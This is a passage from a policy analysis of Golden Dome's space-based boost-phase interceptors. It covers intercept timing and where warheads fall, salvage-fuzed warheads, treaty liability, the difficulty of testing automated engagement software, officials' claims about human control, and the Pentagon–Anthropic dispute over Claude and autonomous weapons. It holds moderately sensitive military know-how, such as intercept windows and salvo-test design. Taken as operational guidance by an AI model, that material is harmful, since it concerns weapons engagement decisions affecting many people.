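By the reach formula, an interceptor 300 kilometres from the meeting point needs about 95 seconds to get there. If it leaves at 65 seconds, when the defence first has a firing solution, it hits the liquid-propellant model at 160 seconds, and the warhead lands in north-eastern China or the Russian Far East. To keep the warhead from landing in either country, the interceptor would have to wait until about 125 seconds to leave. An officer could use that extra minute to think. But if the interceptor then missed, no other could arrive in time, whereas firing immediately might leave a slim chance for a second shot.

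An interceptor at the edge of its reach has no time to spare. To protect Canada, the defence must hit a missile aimed at the East Coast by 233 seconds instead of 239 for the liquid model, and by 155 instead of 167 for the more demanding solid one. By the inverse-square rule, the constellation must then grow by about 8 per cent for the liquid missile and 28 per cent for the solid one. If the defence also allows 30 seconds for a decision against the solid missile, the increase is about 44 per cent, on top of the interceptors needed for the pause itself.

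In theory, hitting the liquid model at about 225 seconds would drop the warhead into the Arctic Ocean or the Bering Sea on all three of these paths. But the defender would need to know the missile's type and thrust almost exactly, because each extra second of burning at that point moves the impact by 150 to 300 kilometres. The engine also may not stop at the instant of the collision. Barton and colleagues judge that the available intervals are only slightly longer than the uncertainties in the missile's flight.

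The kill vehicle is also poorly suited to arriving at a set time. Its steering rules are meant to ensure a collision, regardless of when it happens. Once the interceptor's rocket has burned out, the kill vehicle can delay its arrival only by using its limited fuel. In the study's preliminary analysis, ordinary steering corrected about half of the timing error in the best geometry and might increase the error in some cases.

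No officer could compare the risk to Siberia with the risk to Alaska in the half-minute that the larger constellations allow. The software would need a rule for choosing when to hit the missile, so officials would have to decide before any launch which countries' territory they were willing to put at risk. A rule based only on the risk to American territory would be the simplest to write and would leave the most time to fire.

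### Wartime and empty land

The American Physical Society wrote in 2025 that it may be impossible to time a hit so that live warheads don't fall on other countries. It argued that this matters less than it seems because the warhead would fall short during a nuclear war and would probably explode in or over a thinly populated area.

The population argument is strong for northern Siberia. The society says that a nuclear explosion over a city could reduce 100 square miles (about 260 square kilometres) to rubble. Yakutia, the Russian region under many of these paths, has about one person for every three square kilometres, so an area that size would hold fewer than 100 people on average, though fallout could reach many more. In north-eastern China, with roughly 100 people per square kilometre, the same area would hold about 26,000. The argument would be weakest for a missile from Iran, which has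 no ICBM today. Many paths from Iran to the United States cross western Europe, and according to the 2003 study the defender would have about 10 seconds to avoid hitting that region with a liquid-propellant missile and 20 with a solid one.

The wartime argument depends on which countries are at war. If North Korea attacks the United States, for example, Russia and Canada may still be at peace when the warhead lands.

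An accidental launch is a harder case, because nobody is at war. Suppose a missile leaves a Chinese silo near Hami by mistake and heads for Washington. Its path crosses Mongolia and then nearly 3,000 kilometres of Russia. If the intercept succeeds, a Chinese warhead could explode on Russian soil minutes after an American weapon fired from orbit. This would still kill far fewer people than letting the missile reach an American city. But Russian officers would have to work out what had happened while their warning systems showed an American weapon firing and a nuclear explosion in Russia. The warhead might not be armed in an accidental launch, but a defender could not count on that.

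A mistaken shot at a satellite launcher or a test missile does not create the same danger, because no live warhead would fall. The wreckage could still land outside the areas the launching country had cleared of aircraft and ships.

### Warheads that explode when hit

An attacker can build a warhead to detonate when something strikes it, which is called salvage fuzing. The warhead would explode in space and not fall on anyone, but the explosion could blind the defence's sensors and help other missiles in the same salvo get through. The American Physical Society says a warhead without such a fuze might also explode if its makers did not design it to stay safe in a collision.

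Interceptors typically meet a North Korean missile 400 to 500 kilometres from its launch site and about 200 kilometres up, often above north-eastern China. The horizon from that height is about 1,600 kilometres away, so a large nuclear explosion there could send a damaging electromagnetic pulse over parts of China, Russia, Japan and both Koreas. Its radiation could also disable satellites, as Starfish Prime did in 1962. An attacker that expected the warhead to be destroyed anyway would lose little by adding a fuze that detonates it on interception. Barton and colleagues allowed for radiation from a nuclear explosion in space when they designed their kill vehicle.

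### Debris and the next layer of defence

Supporters often present boost-phase interception as the first of several layers of defence. A hit early enough to prevent the release of decoys would make midcourse interception easier, but a slightly late hit could make it harder by leaving the warhead to continue towards the United States among pieces of the booster on much the same path. The collision might also set the warhead tumbling or leave it attached to part of a fuel tank, so that it no longer looks like a normal warhead to the midcourse sensors.

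The midcourse crews would also need to know whether the warhead was still live. From a distance, a dead warhead can look the same as a working one, so the crews might have to fire at it anyway. In a salvo, each warhead in doubt would use up interceptors needed for other missiles. A broken booster could easily produce enough unidentified pieces to exhaust the existing ground-based system's entire stock of interceptors.

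Barton and colleagues conclude that a boost-phase intercept could in some cases make midcourse defence harder. Kleppner and colleagues think it could still contribute to a layered defence if the next layer can cope with unpredictable debris. The two judgements are closer than they may appear, because both depend on a midcourse ability that nobody has demonstrated.

### Consent, warning and liability

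The American Physical Society's 2003 study excluded foreign policy, and its 2025 report calls shortfall "a complex political and humanitarian problem" but does not try to solve it. Boese's *Study Casts Doubt on Boost-Phase Missile Defense*, written for the Arms Control Association after the 2003 study, notes that commanders would have little or no time to consult their superiors before firing. They would hardly have time to consult Russia, China or Canada either. According to Boese, the Pentagon replied that it could build a fast enough interceptor, but that does not address where the warhead would land.

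Consent would therefore have to come years earlier, and Canada is the country most likely to discuss it. Canadian officers already work alongside Americans in NORAD, the joint command that warns of missile attacks. Canada declined to take part in American missile defence in 2005, but its government held talks about joining Golden Dome in 2025. Russia and China seem very unlikely to agree in advance to let a warhead fall on their territory.

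Warning a country that a warhead may land there is more practical than getting its consent. A warhead headed for northern Siberia would stay in flight for roughly ten to fifteen minutes after the hit. Once the engine has stopped, trackers can calculate where the warhead will fall, so the United States could give that country's government several minutes' notice. Under a 1971 agreement, Washington and Moscow must tell each other at once of an accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation and a risk of war. The warning would help only if the other government believed it, and the United States would be reporting a falling nuclear warhead just after firing a weapon of its own.

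The main treaty on liability is the 1972 Space Liability Convention, which the United States, Russia, China and Canada have joined. It makes a country "absolutely liable" for damage that its space objects cause on the Earth's surface, whether or not it was at fault. An interceptor launched from an American satellite would count as an American space object, but a North Korean warhead would do the damage. Washington could argue that North Korea caused it by launching the missile. Canada could answer that the warhead would have passed overhead if the interceptor had not stopped the missile's engine. The convention makes no exception for self-defence.

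The nearest precedent also involves northern Canada, where Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, scattered radioactive debris when it broke up on re-entry in January 1978. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981. The convention applies a different rule to damage in space. If an interceptor wrongly destroys another country's satellite launcher there, a country is liable only if it was at fault, so a court or commission might have to decide whether an error by automatic software counts as fault.

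## Testing engagement software, from the Strategic Defense Initiative to Golden Dome

The rules for which rocket to shoot at, and when to hit it, would be written into software. Nobody can rehearse a real nuclear attack, so the first full test of that software would be the attack itself. In the 1980s, when Reagan proposed a shield against the whole Soviet missile force under the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), computer scientists argued about whether anyone could trust such software, and most of their arguments apply to Golden Dome.

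### Parnas's argument

David Parnas, a computer scientist who had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft, sat on the SDI organisation's panel on battle-management computing. He did not object to weapons research in general, but he resigned on 28 June 1985 and gave his reasons in eight short essays, published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). He begins by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. If a bridge holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes, it will hold 15, because a small change in load causes a small change in strain. In software, one changed digit can send the program down a path that nobody has tried.

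He then lists six features of the SDI software:

1. **Unknown targets.** Programmers have to assume something about enemy missiles to write code that recognises and tracks them. The enemy can change its missiles and decoys on the day.
2. **An unknown network.** The attacker may jam links and destroy satellites, so nobody can know in advance which parts will be working.
3. **No realistic rehearsal.** Even small changes to aircraft software go through ground and flight tests, and faults still turn up in combat.
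4. **No time for repairs.** Programmers usually make software reliable by fixing it in use. Parnas wrote that debugging notes could be found on the walls of trucks that carried computers used in Vietnam. An attack would be over too soon for that, and would leave little room for people to intervene.
5. **Hard deadlines under an unknown load.** The computers must finish on time, but the amount of work depends on the attack.
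6. **Size and constant change.** The program would be larger than any before it, and separate teams would keep altering its parts.

Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". He did not claim that the system was certain to fail, but even if it worked, a president would have no good reason to rely on it beforehand.

### The Eastport panel's loosely coupled design

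The panel he had left, the Eastport Study Group, published *Summer Study 1985* (December 1985). Its members accepted that the software would contain errors and that no full-scale test was possible short of war. But they thought the system was feasible if designers planned the software first and the weapons around it, and they criticised contractors for doing the reverse.

The panel proposed dividing the satellites into battle groups. Each group would track and shoot at nearby missiles without detailed orders from above, while a central command kept the power to release weapons and could choose to arm only some of the groups. Engineers could then test one group and infer how the rest would behave. The panel compared this with the way planners judge American ICBMs. If a missile type hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, they expect about the same success rate in a real attack.

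Groups that don't coordinate sometimes shoot at the same missile. The panel estimated that this duplication would require about 20 per cent more shots, though the analysis behind the figure was never made available, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988). In a simple model where ten missiles rise together and each interceptor picks one at random, five interceptors cover about four different missiles, which fits the panel's estimate. Covering nine missiles takes about 22 interceptors. A lack of coordination therefore adds few shots for a thin defence but many for one that has to stop nearly every missile.

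By the American Physical Society's figures, a constellation sized for ten solid-propellant Hwasong-18s would have about 22 interceptors in range on average. If each interceptor chose its target at random, they would typically leave one missile untargeted.

The comparison with ICBMs also has a weakness, because missiles mostly fail one at a time, from a bad part in one of them, while identical satellites run identical software and could all fail together. Suppose that real attack conditions have a one-in-ten chance of triggering a fault in a battle group. The chance of losing ten groups would be one in ten billion if they failed independently, but one in ten if they shared the faulty program. The panel saw this problem and suggested that different companies write the software for different groups. Golden Dome began with 12 companies, but a production contract for one design would remove that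 protection.

### The 1988 assessment

Congress had asked the Office of Technology Assessment whether the software requirements could be met. The advisory panel for its report included both Parnas and Charles Seitz, who had shaped the Eastport report. The office found a "significant" probability, meaning one large enough to take seriously, that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war. It defined a catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 per cent of performance, a threshold it acknowledged was arbitrary. It gave no number for the probability because it found no sound way to calculate one.

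It based that judgement on what large systems that people already trust have in common. The table compares its findings for three systems with a judgement about current plans for boost-phase interceptors in orbit, which relies on what officials have made public.

| Feature of trusted systems | Telephone network | Safeguard (1970s missile defence) | SDI | Interceptors in orbit, 2026 (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
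| Long and rough use | Yes | No | No | No |
| Predictable surroundings | Yes | No | No | No |
| A failure costs little | Yes | No | No | No |
| Stable requirements | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Well-understood predecessors | Yes | Yes | No | Partly: satellite networks, midcourse fire control |
| Simple design | Yes | Unclear | Unknown | Not public |
| Disciplined development | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Not public |

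Even the telephone network needed years of use to earn its reputation for reliability. Engineers who worked on it wrote to Congress that new equipment rarely performed reliably at first, and that new software went in with about one error per thousand lines despite rigorous testing. When something failed, they could reroute calls while they fixed it.

SDI officials replied that they could manage the software problems and test the system well enough by simulating it and testing its parts. They pointed out that the United States had deployed the Minuteman ICBM and the Aegis ship defence without complete system tests. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, rejected claims that the software would be unreliable and that the Soviet Union could easily jam the links. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft reply to Parnas, made the narrower argument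 that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs.

Minuteman is a weak precedent because each missile flies alone and the Air Force can test them one by one. Aegis is a better one. Its crews have since used it in combat many times, but they could learn from each engagement before the next. The point about verification is correct in principle, but Parnas objected that in practice nobody could write down exactly what the program ought to do.

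### Which premises still hold

Simulation has improved the most. Computers can run an engagement millions of times with different missiles, weather and failures, and feeding simulated data to real satellites, as the Eastport panel suggested, is now far cheaper. But faster computers don't make testing complete. The Office of Technology Assessment cites an estimate that trying every sum on an eight-digit calculator, at one a second, would take 1.3 billion years. A computer that tried a billion a second would need about 15 months. If the calculator added three numbers instead of two, the same computer would need 250 million years.

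The larger problem is showing that the simulation matches reality. Engineers normally check a simulation by comparing its predictions with real events, which is possible for some parts of a boost-phase engagement. The software could run on live satellite data with its weapons switched off and record what it would have shot at. With more than 300 launches to orbit a year, this would be a good test of how quickly it gets a track and how often it mistakes a satellite launcher for a missile. It would reveal little about how the software would handle a salvo or enemy jamming. Parnas's premise about rehearsal has therefore weakened for tracking and false alarms, but not for the battle itself.

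Combat has produced evidence that was missing in 1985. Patriot, Aegis and Israel's Arrow have all shot down ballistic missiles in war, and American warships defeated hundreds of drones in the Red Sea. This shows that networked, highly automated defences can work, and that crews and programmers can improve them between attacks. But all the ballistic missiles had shorter ranges than an ICBM, and the defenders hit them well after their engines had stopped, so these engagements did not test a decision made 45 seconds after launch.

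Software is also easier to repair now, because operators routinely load new programs onto satellites in orbit. But they can't do this during a three-minute boost phase. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud because of a timekeeping error in its software. The missile killed 28 American soldiers, and the corrected software arrived the next day.

Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, has gone much further than Parnas expected. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. In 2009 an Australian team proved the correctness of seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took about 20 person-years, but AI systems that can write proofs should reduce the labor required.

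For interceptors, formal verification best suits rules that people can state exactly. Engineers might prove that a satellite never fires outside its authorised region or after its authority has lapsed, and that a kill vehicle always obeys a genuine abort command. Such proofs would address some of the worst outcomes of automatic fire, though they would assume that clocks, sensors and processors work properly. Engineers can't verify the most important judgement this way, because no one can write an exact specification for "this rocket is an attack".

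Parnas's premise about unknown missiles still holds almost unchanged, since North Korea can fly a new type before the United States has updated its software. His premise about a damaged network also holds. He wrote that fault-tolerant software had succeeded only where people could predict the likely failures from experience, the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. But a jammer causes many failures at once, the smallest adequate constellation has no spare interceptors, and a missed deadline lets a warhead through.

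Computing power is no longer scarce, which weakens the premise about load. Size is also less of an obstacle, since programs far larger than those of 1985 are now common. Tight dependence between the parts could still be an obstacle. General Guetlein wants no seams between Golden Dome's weapons and says that "it all needs to be one system", Defense Daily reports. The Eastport panel would have agreed if he means common interfaces, but not if he means that each weapon's shot would depend on a shared picture of the whole battle. The panel warned against that dependence because testers could not then judge the system from its parts.

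### Learned models that sort and assign targets

Parnas doubted that artificial intelligence would help, but he was writing mainly about programs built from rules that experts supply. He asked whether any human expert could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight, because if none could, there would be no rules to put in the program.

Machine learning avoids that problem by finding patterns in examples. According to Defense Daily, Guetlein wants AI to combine data from military, commercial and allied sensors, choose the best weapon for each threat and judge whether a shot succeeded. He has not said which of these tasks would use learned models rather than ordinary programs.

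Assigning interceptors to missiles is easier to test than sorting attacks from harmless launches, because a short conventional program can check each proposed assignment. The program can reject a plan that sends two interceptors to one missile while ignoring another, or that uses a satellite out of range. A learned model could therefore suggest assignments without anyone having to trust it fully. Sorting can't be checked this way, because nobody knows until later whether a launch was an attack.

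A learned sorter also needs examples, and North Korea's newest missiles have flown only a few times, so developers would have to train it largely on simulated flights. If they then test it on flights from the same simulator, a high score mostly shows that it has learned the simulator, and the test would not reveal its mistakes about real missiles.

Evidence from other fields suggests the gap can be large. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues at Berkeley rebuilt the test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original method as closely as they could. Image classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures. WILDS, a collection of test sets released in 2021, includes satellite photographs taken some years after the training images. Models did worse on the later photographs, and worst on those from Africa. Larger models trained on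 more varied data have since narrowed such gaps for photographs, but the record of missile launches lacks that variety.

These results show why a laboratory score is poor evidence about a new missile, though they don't predict the error rate of a missile classifier, which would look at simpler data. If an error rate of 1 per cent in testing became 10 per cent in service, automatic fire over China, Russia and North Korea would produce about 11 wrong shots a year instead of one. A model can also have high confidence in a wrong classification of an unfamiliar object, so holding fire when the model's confidence is low would prevent only some of these errors. Testers could reduce the problem by keeping some missile types out of the training data and measuring how the model handles them.

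### What the four gates would test

Golden Dome's prize competition tests interceptors at four gates, and the early ones would show almost nothing about how well the software makes decisions. Guetlein says the first two cover designs, components and building an interceptor that can go into space. He mentions no requirement at either gate to find a missile, decide whether it is hostile or choose among several. He has not said whether the demonstration in space at Gate Three includes hitting a rocket while its engine is burning.

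Gate Four is the first gate that could test the whole chain from sensor to shot, because it requires the interceptor to work as part of the wider system. Officials have not published how many missiles the test would involve, whether the software would have advance information about the launches, or whether the test would include rockets that the software should not attack. One interceptor hitting one expected target would not test any of Parnas's six premises.

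A few successes would also be weak evidence of reliability. If an interceptor worked in all four of its test flights, testers could only say with 95 per cent confidence that it works more than about 47 per cent of the time. To show 90 per cent reliability at the same confidence, they would need 29 successes in a row, under conditions like those of a real attack.

Gopalaswamy and Dant searched Golden Dome's contract awards for the rule that connects sensor to shooter, a model for rehearsing that rule and a test that would prove it, and found none of the three. They want the government to specify the decision software as a separate component with open interfaces and to put a neutral integrator in charge of it. They belong to the industry that would get the work, but the Eastport panel gave similar advice about open interfaces in 1985.

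That finding may be too strong. In 2025 the Space Force asked companies for ideas on both interceptors and fire control, and Bloomberg's report of the November 2026 cuts described a separate group of firms writing the software to control the armed satellites, so the Pentagon has apparently bought some of this software. There is no public information on what the contracts require the software to decide or how those decisions will be tested. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing of any weapon that selects its own targets, which would include this software, but sets no pass mark.

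### Who checks the results

Space Systems Command set the gates and also reports the results to Guetlein. In July 2026 the Space Force chose the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University as an independent technical adviser on the interceptors. The laboratory's task is to keep the companies' designs consistent with the overall system, not to judge whether the system works.

That judgement traditionally belongs to the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, which Congress created in 1983 to report to it independently of the people buying the weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military officers and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. The Pentagon described the lost functions as redundant and expected to save about $300 million a year. The law still requires the office's report before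 a major weapons programme moves to full production, but the office has fewer people to plan tests or question a contractor's simulation, just as the Pentagon starts to buy weapons that depend on both testing and simulation.

The American Physical Society lists getting independent evaluations, and acting on them, among the challenges of missile defence. One member of its study group, Philip Coyle, had run the test office in the 1990s. The society estimates that the United States has spent about $400 billion on missile defence over more than 65 years, and finds that no system has yet been shown to work against realistic ICBM threats. Parnas made a similar complaint in 1985, writing that all the members of his panel stood to profit if the programme continued and that none had built real battle-management software.

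### A salvo test with live boosters

The most informative test short of war would launch several ICBM-sized rockets within a few minutes. The software would have no advance notice of the launch times and would have to divide the targets among the interceptors. A good test would also include a satellite launcher that the software should ignore.

The testers could avoid needing thousands of satellites by launching the targets just as a bunched group of interceptors passed overhead. A satellite crosses a circle of 400 kilometres' radius in about 100 seconds, so a short delay on the launch pad could postpone the test until the group's orbit next passed over the site. Choosing the launch time to suit the interceptors would also make the test less realistic, since a real attacker would pick the moment that suited it best. An additional ICBM costs $20 million, so ten targets would cost $200 million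 at that price, and purpose-built American ones would probably cost more. The United States would have to clear large areas of sea and air for the wreckage, and warn Russia and China that ten large rockets were about to launch within minutes of each other.

No country is known to have run a test like this from orbit. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences barred the United States and the Soviet Union from testing space-based interceptors against missiles, and since the United States left it in 2002 it has had no such interceptors in orbit to test. The closest American test was in September 1986, when the SDI organisation made two spacecraft collide while both were under power. They had launched on the same rocket, so neither had to find an unexpected target. Even the ground-based defence has tested only a small salvo, firing two interceptors at one target in 2019.

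The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space rules out any test that includes the radiation and radio blackout a nuclear explosion in space would cause. Engineers would have to rely on simulations built partly on data from tests that ended more than 60 years ago.

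## Official statements on human control and physicists' timelines

Officials have often described how much control people will have over Golden Dome, but they seldom say which part of the shield they mean. A person may have no time to decide before an orbiting interceptor must fire at a fast-burning missile, but ten minutes or more before one must fire in midcourse. A promise of human control can therefore be true of the shield as a whole but false of the boost phase.

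### Former officials in August 2025

General Guetlein took charge of Golden Dome in July 2025. Two days into the job, he told a conference that his first task was a command-and-control network and that space-based interceptors were difficult but feasible, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Guetlein Talks Golden Dome Priorities, Says Missile Interceptors are Feasible*.

At the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance event on 27 August, Lisa Porter, the former Pentagon research official, said "There's not going to be a man", either in the loop or on it. She was describing command of the whole defence during a large attack by a power such as China. As an example, she said that an interceptor chasing a gliding weapon has about seven seconds to find it after the last outside update.

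Those seven seconds are weaker evidence than she suggested because they come after the interceptor has left. They rule out a person steering it but not a person approving the launch. The number of missiles is a better argument. If all 110 missiles in China's densest silo field launched together, an officer with 30 seconds would have about a quarter of a second to decide on each, but could still approve firing at all of them at once.

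Porter's position also rested partly on how she wanted the system built. She wanted experiments without people in the loop even for attacks of about five missiles, when people might have time to decide, because she thought the military would otherwise never give up its "dependency on the human-in-the-loop".

Two other former officials on the panel doubted that interceptors in orbit should target missiles during their boost phase. Michael Griffin, who had been Porter's superior at the Pentagon, called it "basically a fool's errand" and put the chance of getting a shot at a given booster below 1 per cent. His figure agrees with the physicists' if he meant the chance that a particular interceptor is in range, which is between one in 180 and one in 720 for the cases they modelled. It is far too low if he meant the chance that at least one interceptor in a whole fleet is in range, since a fleet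 of 2,000 would have an average of two or three in range of a Hwasong-18.

Griffin also thought that interceptors in orbit could probably not stop gliding weapons. The interceptors would have to re-enter the atmosphere and could not see during peak heating. A shallow, fuel-saving dive would take about half an hour, and the glider would have hit its target by then. He preferred to use the interceptors in midcourse, where they would have 10 to 20 minutes. If the Pentagon followed his advice, they would work in the phase that leaves a person the most time to decide.

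John Rood, a former Pentagon policy chief, asked what a hit late in the boost phase achieves that a later hit does not, since the warhead flies on and falls short either way. He was right that the warhead falls short after a late boost-phase hit, but once the booster has burned out, destroying it no longer shortens the warhead's flight.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, was the first major AI developer to agree to work on the Pentagon's classified networks. It refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and later insisted that AI companies permit all lawful uses.

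In January 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed a hypothetical nuclear attack, and they disagree about what was said. According to a defence official quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, Michael asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an ICBM. The official described the reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as an offer to work it out if the Pentagon called. An Anthropic spokesperson called this "patently false" and said the company had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

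In early March, Michael gave Pirate Wires (2026) his own account. He said he had described to Anthropic a hypersonic barrage that left 90 seconds to act, too little time for a human. He said the company answered that this might be an exception but wanted a call each time one came up. On a podcast aired on 6 March, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he said the company had granted exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm. He objected that he could not predict every use for the next 20 years.

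Anthropic disputed parts of Michael's account. It cited an earlier statement in which Amodei said that military decisions belong to the government and that the company had never objected to particular operations. It also argued that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons.

In both accounts, Anthropic was prepared to allow missile defence in some form, but the accounts differ on whether it had already given permission or wanted to be asked each time. Michael's complaint resembles the case for pre-delegated fire authority, because permission is useless if someone has to request it during the boost phase. An exception written into the contract beforehand would have caused no delay.

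Neither side has explained what a system like Claude would do in a boost-phase engagement. Michael told Pirate Wires that AI might tell a decoy from a missile and choose which weapon to use. Choosing a weapon matters in every phase, but sorting decoys from warheads is mainly a midcourse problem, because a boosting missile has not yet released either.

Other Pentagon statements from the same weeks are hard to reconcile with Michael's. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said on 26 February that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons. Under the Pentagon's directive, an interceptor that selects its target is autonomous even if a supervisor can stop it. A senior defence official also promised that a human would remain in the loop for every decision on whether to use nuclear weapons. That promise does not cover space-based interceptors,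 which carry no warhead.

President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and on 4 March Anthropic received a letter designating it a supply-chain risk. Amodei called the designation legally unsound and said the company would challenge it in court, according to Mint's *Pentagon vs Anthropic*. By September a California court had ruled for Anthropic, but a federal appeals court in Washington had yet to decide a parallel case, Yang reported in Chinese on the news site Wallstreetcn. Michael said the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers. Constantin (2026) also reported this in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. The National Security Agency kept a contract with Anthropic that drops the "any lawful use" wording, according to The Cipher Brief.

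### Officials' statements from April to September 2026

On 23 April, at the Virginia base that hosts Golden Dome's first site, Guetlein promised a shield that would be "layered, integrated, and automated" (Edwards, 2026, *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*). Speaking there about regional defence, Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, argued for replacing isolated systems that wait for human decisions with an automated network that responds in milliseconds (La Nación, *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*).

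On 19 May, Michael told senators he hoped an interceptor in orbit could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile "in the first 90 seconds of launch", before it released decoys and munitions.

On 11 August, in Huntsville, Alabama, Guetlein said that operators would be able to choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated", and would want more as a fight became more dynamic. Defense Daily reported that he said this just after explaining how to join Patriot, Aegis and other weapons into one system. For an interceptor in orbit, "none" can apply only to the decision to fire, because no crew could calculate the track by hand in time.

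On 14 September he spoke at the Air and Space Forces Association's conference near Washington. Gopalaswamy and Dant quote him as saying that the command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with more automation as a threat accelerates. They quote only fragments, and their phrase "can be" describes what the system would allow, not a commitment to operate it that way.

Guetlein also said that day that the programme had successfully tested its command and control twice, in December 2025 and in the summer, according to MeriTalk's *First Golden Dome Site Is Operational*. The tests probably did not involve an interceptor in orbit, since flight tests of the prototypes do not start until 2027.

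The table sets these claims beside the American Physical Society's clock.

| Speaker and date | What the speaker was describing | Claim | Against the published clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porter, August 2025 | The whole defence in a large attack, with a gliding weapon as the example | No person in or on the loop | Plausible for separate decisions in a large salvo, too strong for a few missiles |
| Michael, March 2026 | Hypersonic missiles, and weapons in orbit that would shoot them | 90 seconds to respond, too few for a person | A person could use some of the 90 seconds if there were more interceptors |
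| Piper, April 2026 | Regional defence | A response in milliseconds | Possible for some computing steps, but cloud can hide a missile for 30 to 45 seconds |
| Michael, May 2026 | A space-based interceptor | A hit within 90 seconds of launch | Automatic fire, and very short reach even then |
| Guetlein, August 2026 | The whole system | Any level of automation | Depends on the layer and the missile |
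| Guetlein, September 2026 | Command and control of the whole system | Full human approval possible in peacetime | Possible in midcourse, but in the boost phase it takes more interceptors |

### Ninety seconds, counted two ways

In March, Michael gave a number for the time to respond to a missile, and in May he gave the same number for the time from launch to impact.

If the March figure is counted from when the defence has a firing solution, it fits the physicists' timeline fairly well. A Hwasong-18 that the defence could first aim at after 45 seconds would be hit at 135 seconds, about half a minute before the latest deadline. An interceptor that gains 4 kilometres a second in speed would have a reach of about 280 kilometres. Human approval would be possible in this case, but it would require more interceptors. Taking 12 seconds for an officer's approval would cut the reach to 230 kilometres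 and raise the number of interceptors needed by nearly half. A 30-second pause would cut the reach to 160 kilometres and roughly triple the number.

Pirate Wires also paraphrased Michael as arguing that it would be impractical to station people in space to take the shot. Stationing them there is unnecessary, because the radio delay to an officer on the ground is at most about half a second.

The March scenario could also describe a missile 90 seconds from its target. Travelling at five times the speed of sound, it would be about 140 kilometres away and inside the atmosphere. Patriot or similar ground-based weapons, which already have automatic modes, would be used against it, so this reading has no bearing on boost-phase interception.

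The May version is far more demanding, since an interceptor could reach only about 100 kilometres against a solid-propellant missile. Against a liquid-propellant missile, the firing solution would come at 65 seconds, and the interceptor would cover only about 30 kilometres in the remaining 25 seconds because it would still be accelerating. Even if fired 15 seconds after launch, it would reach about 220 kilometres.

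The missile might also be too low to hit. After 90 seconds a Hwasong-18 is about 60 kilometres up, some 10 kilometres below the height at which Kleppner and colleagues thought a kill vehicle could start to detect its target. Michael's reason for hurrying also doesn't require a hit so early, because China's DF-31-type missiles probably burn for about 190 seconds and would not normally release warheads or decoys until the engines stopped.

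Michael may have had in mind a shorter-range missile, whose booster burns out sooner, or he may have been using a round number. Either way, his 90-second figure is not evidence of how quickly Golden Dome's sensors will produce a firing solution.

### The critics' case and the replies

Officials and critics mostly agree on how little time there is. Laura Grego, a physicist, and Frederick Lamb, who chaired the American Physical Society's study, say the boost phase of solid-propellant missiles lasts only three minutes. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the programme, write that a large attack leaves "no time for a human decision on each shot". Porter and Michael conclude from the short time that machines must fire. Stein and colleagues conclude that a defence fast enough to work might shoot at peaceful launches, and that the interceptors are a poor choice anyway because attackers can get round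 them cheaply.

Golden Dome's defenders can reply that it will face a small threat first. Guetlein said on 17 September that the 2028 stage is meant to counter a decapitation strike or an attack by a rogue nation. In May he had rejected the Congressional Budget Office's $1.2 trillion estimate as not reflecting "what we're building". Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 shield could be the existing ground-based interceptors with a few additions, such as Patriot batteries and extra protection for Washington and U.S. Strategic Command.

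If that is right, full human approval in peacetime would be easy to promise, because crews already approve launches of the ground-based interceptors. The reply helps much less once orbital interceptors have to hit boosting missiles. A small attack requires fewer interceptors but allows no more time to decide, because one Hwasong-18 burns out as quickly as ten.

Layered defence is a better answer to the shortage of time. Rood called a perfect dome operated from space "unattainium" and wanted orbiting interceptors to be one part of a larger system. Griffin strongly supports the weapons nearest the ground, because the upper atmosphere strips away decoys before those weapons fire. With later layers available, an officer who doubts that a lone rocket is an attack can hold fire and leave it to the interceptors in Alaska, though the missile may have released decoys by then.

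Michael also argues, according to SecurityWeek, that automatic fire carries little risk because the shot takes place in space and the target is "something that's trying to get you". Fewer bystanders are present at that height than around a target on the ground, but his description of the target assumes that the defence already knows the object is an attack, which is what it has to decide. A few rockets each year carry crews, and a successful hit in the boost phase can drop a live warhead on a third country. His argument is much stronger in midcourse, because the defence can calculate where the object is going before it fires.

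### How both accounts could be true

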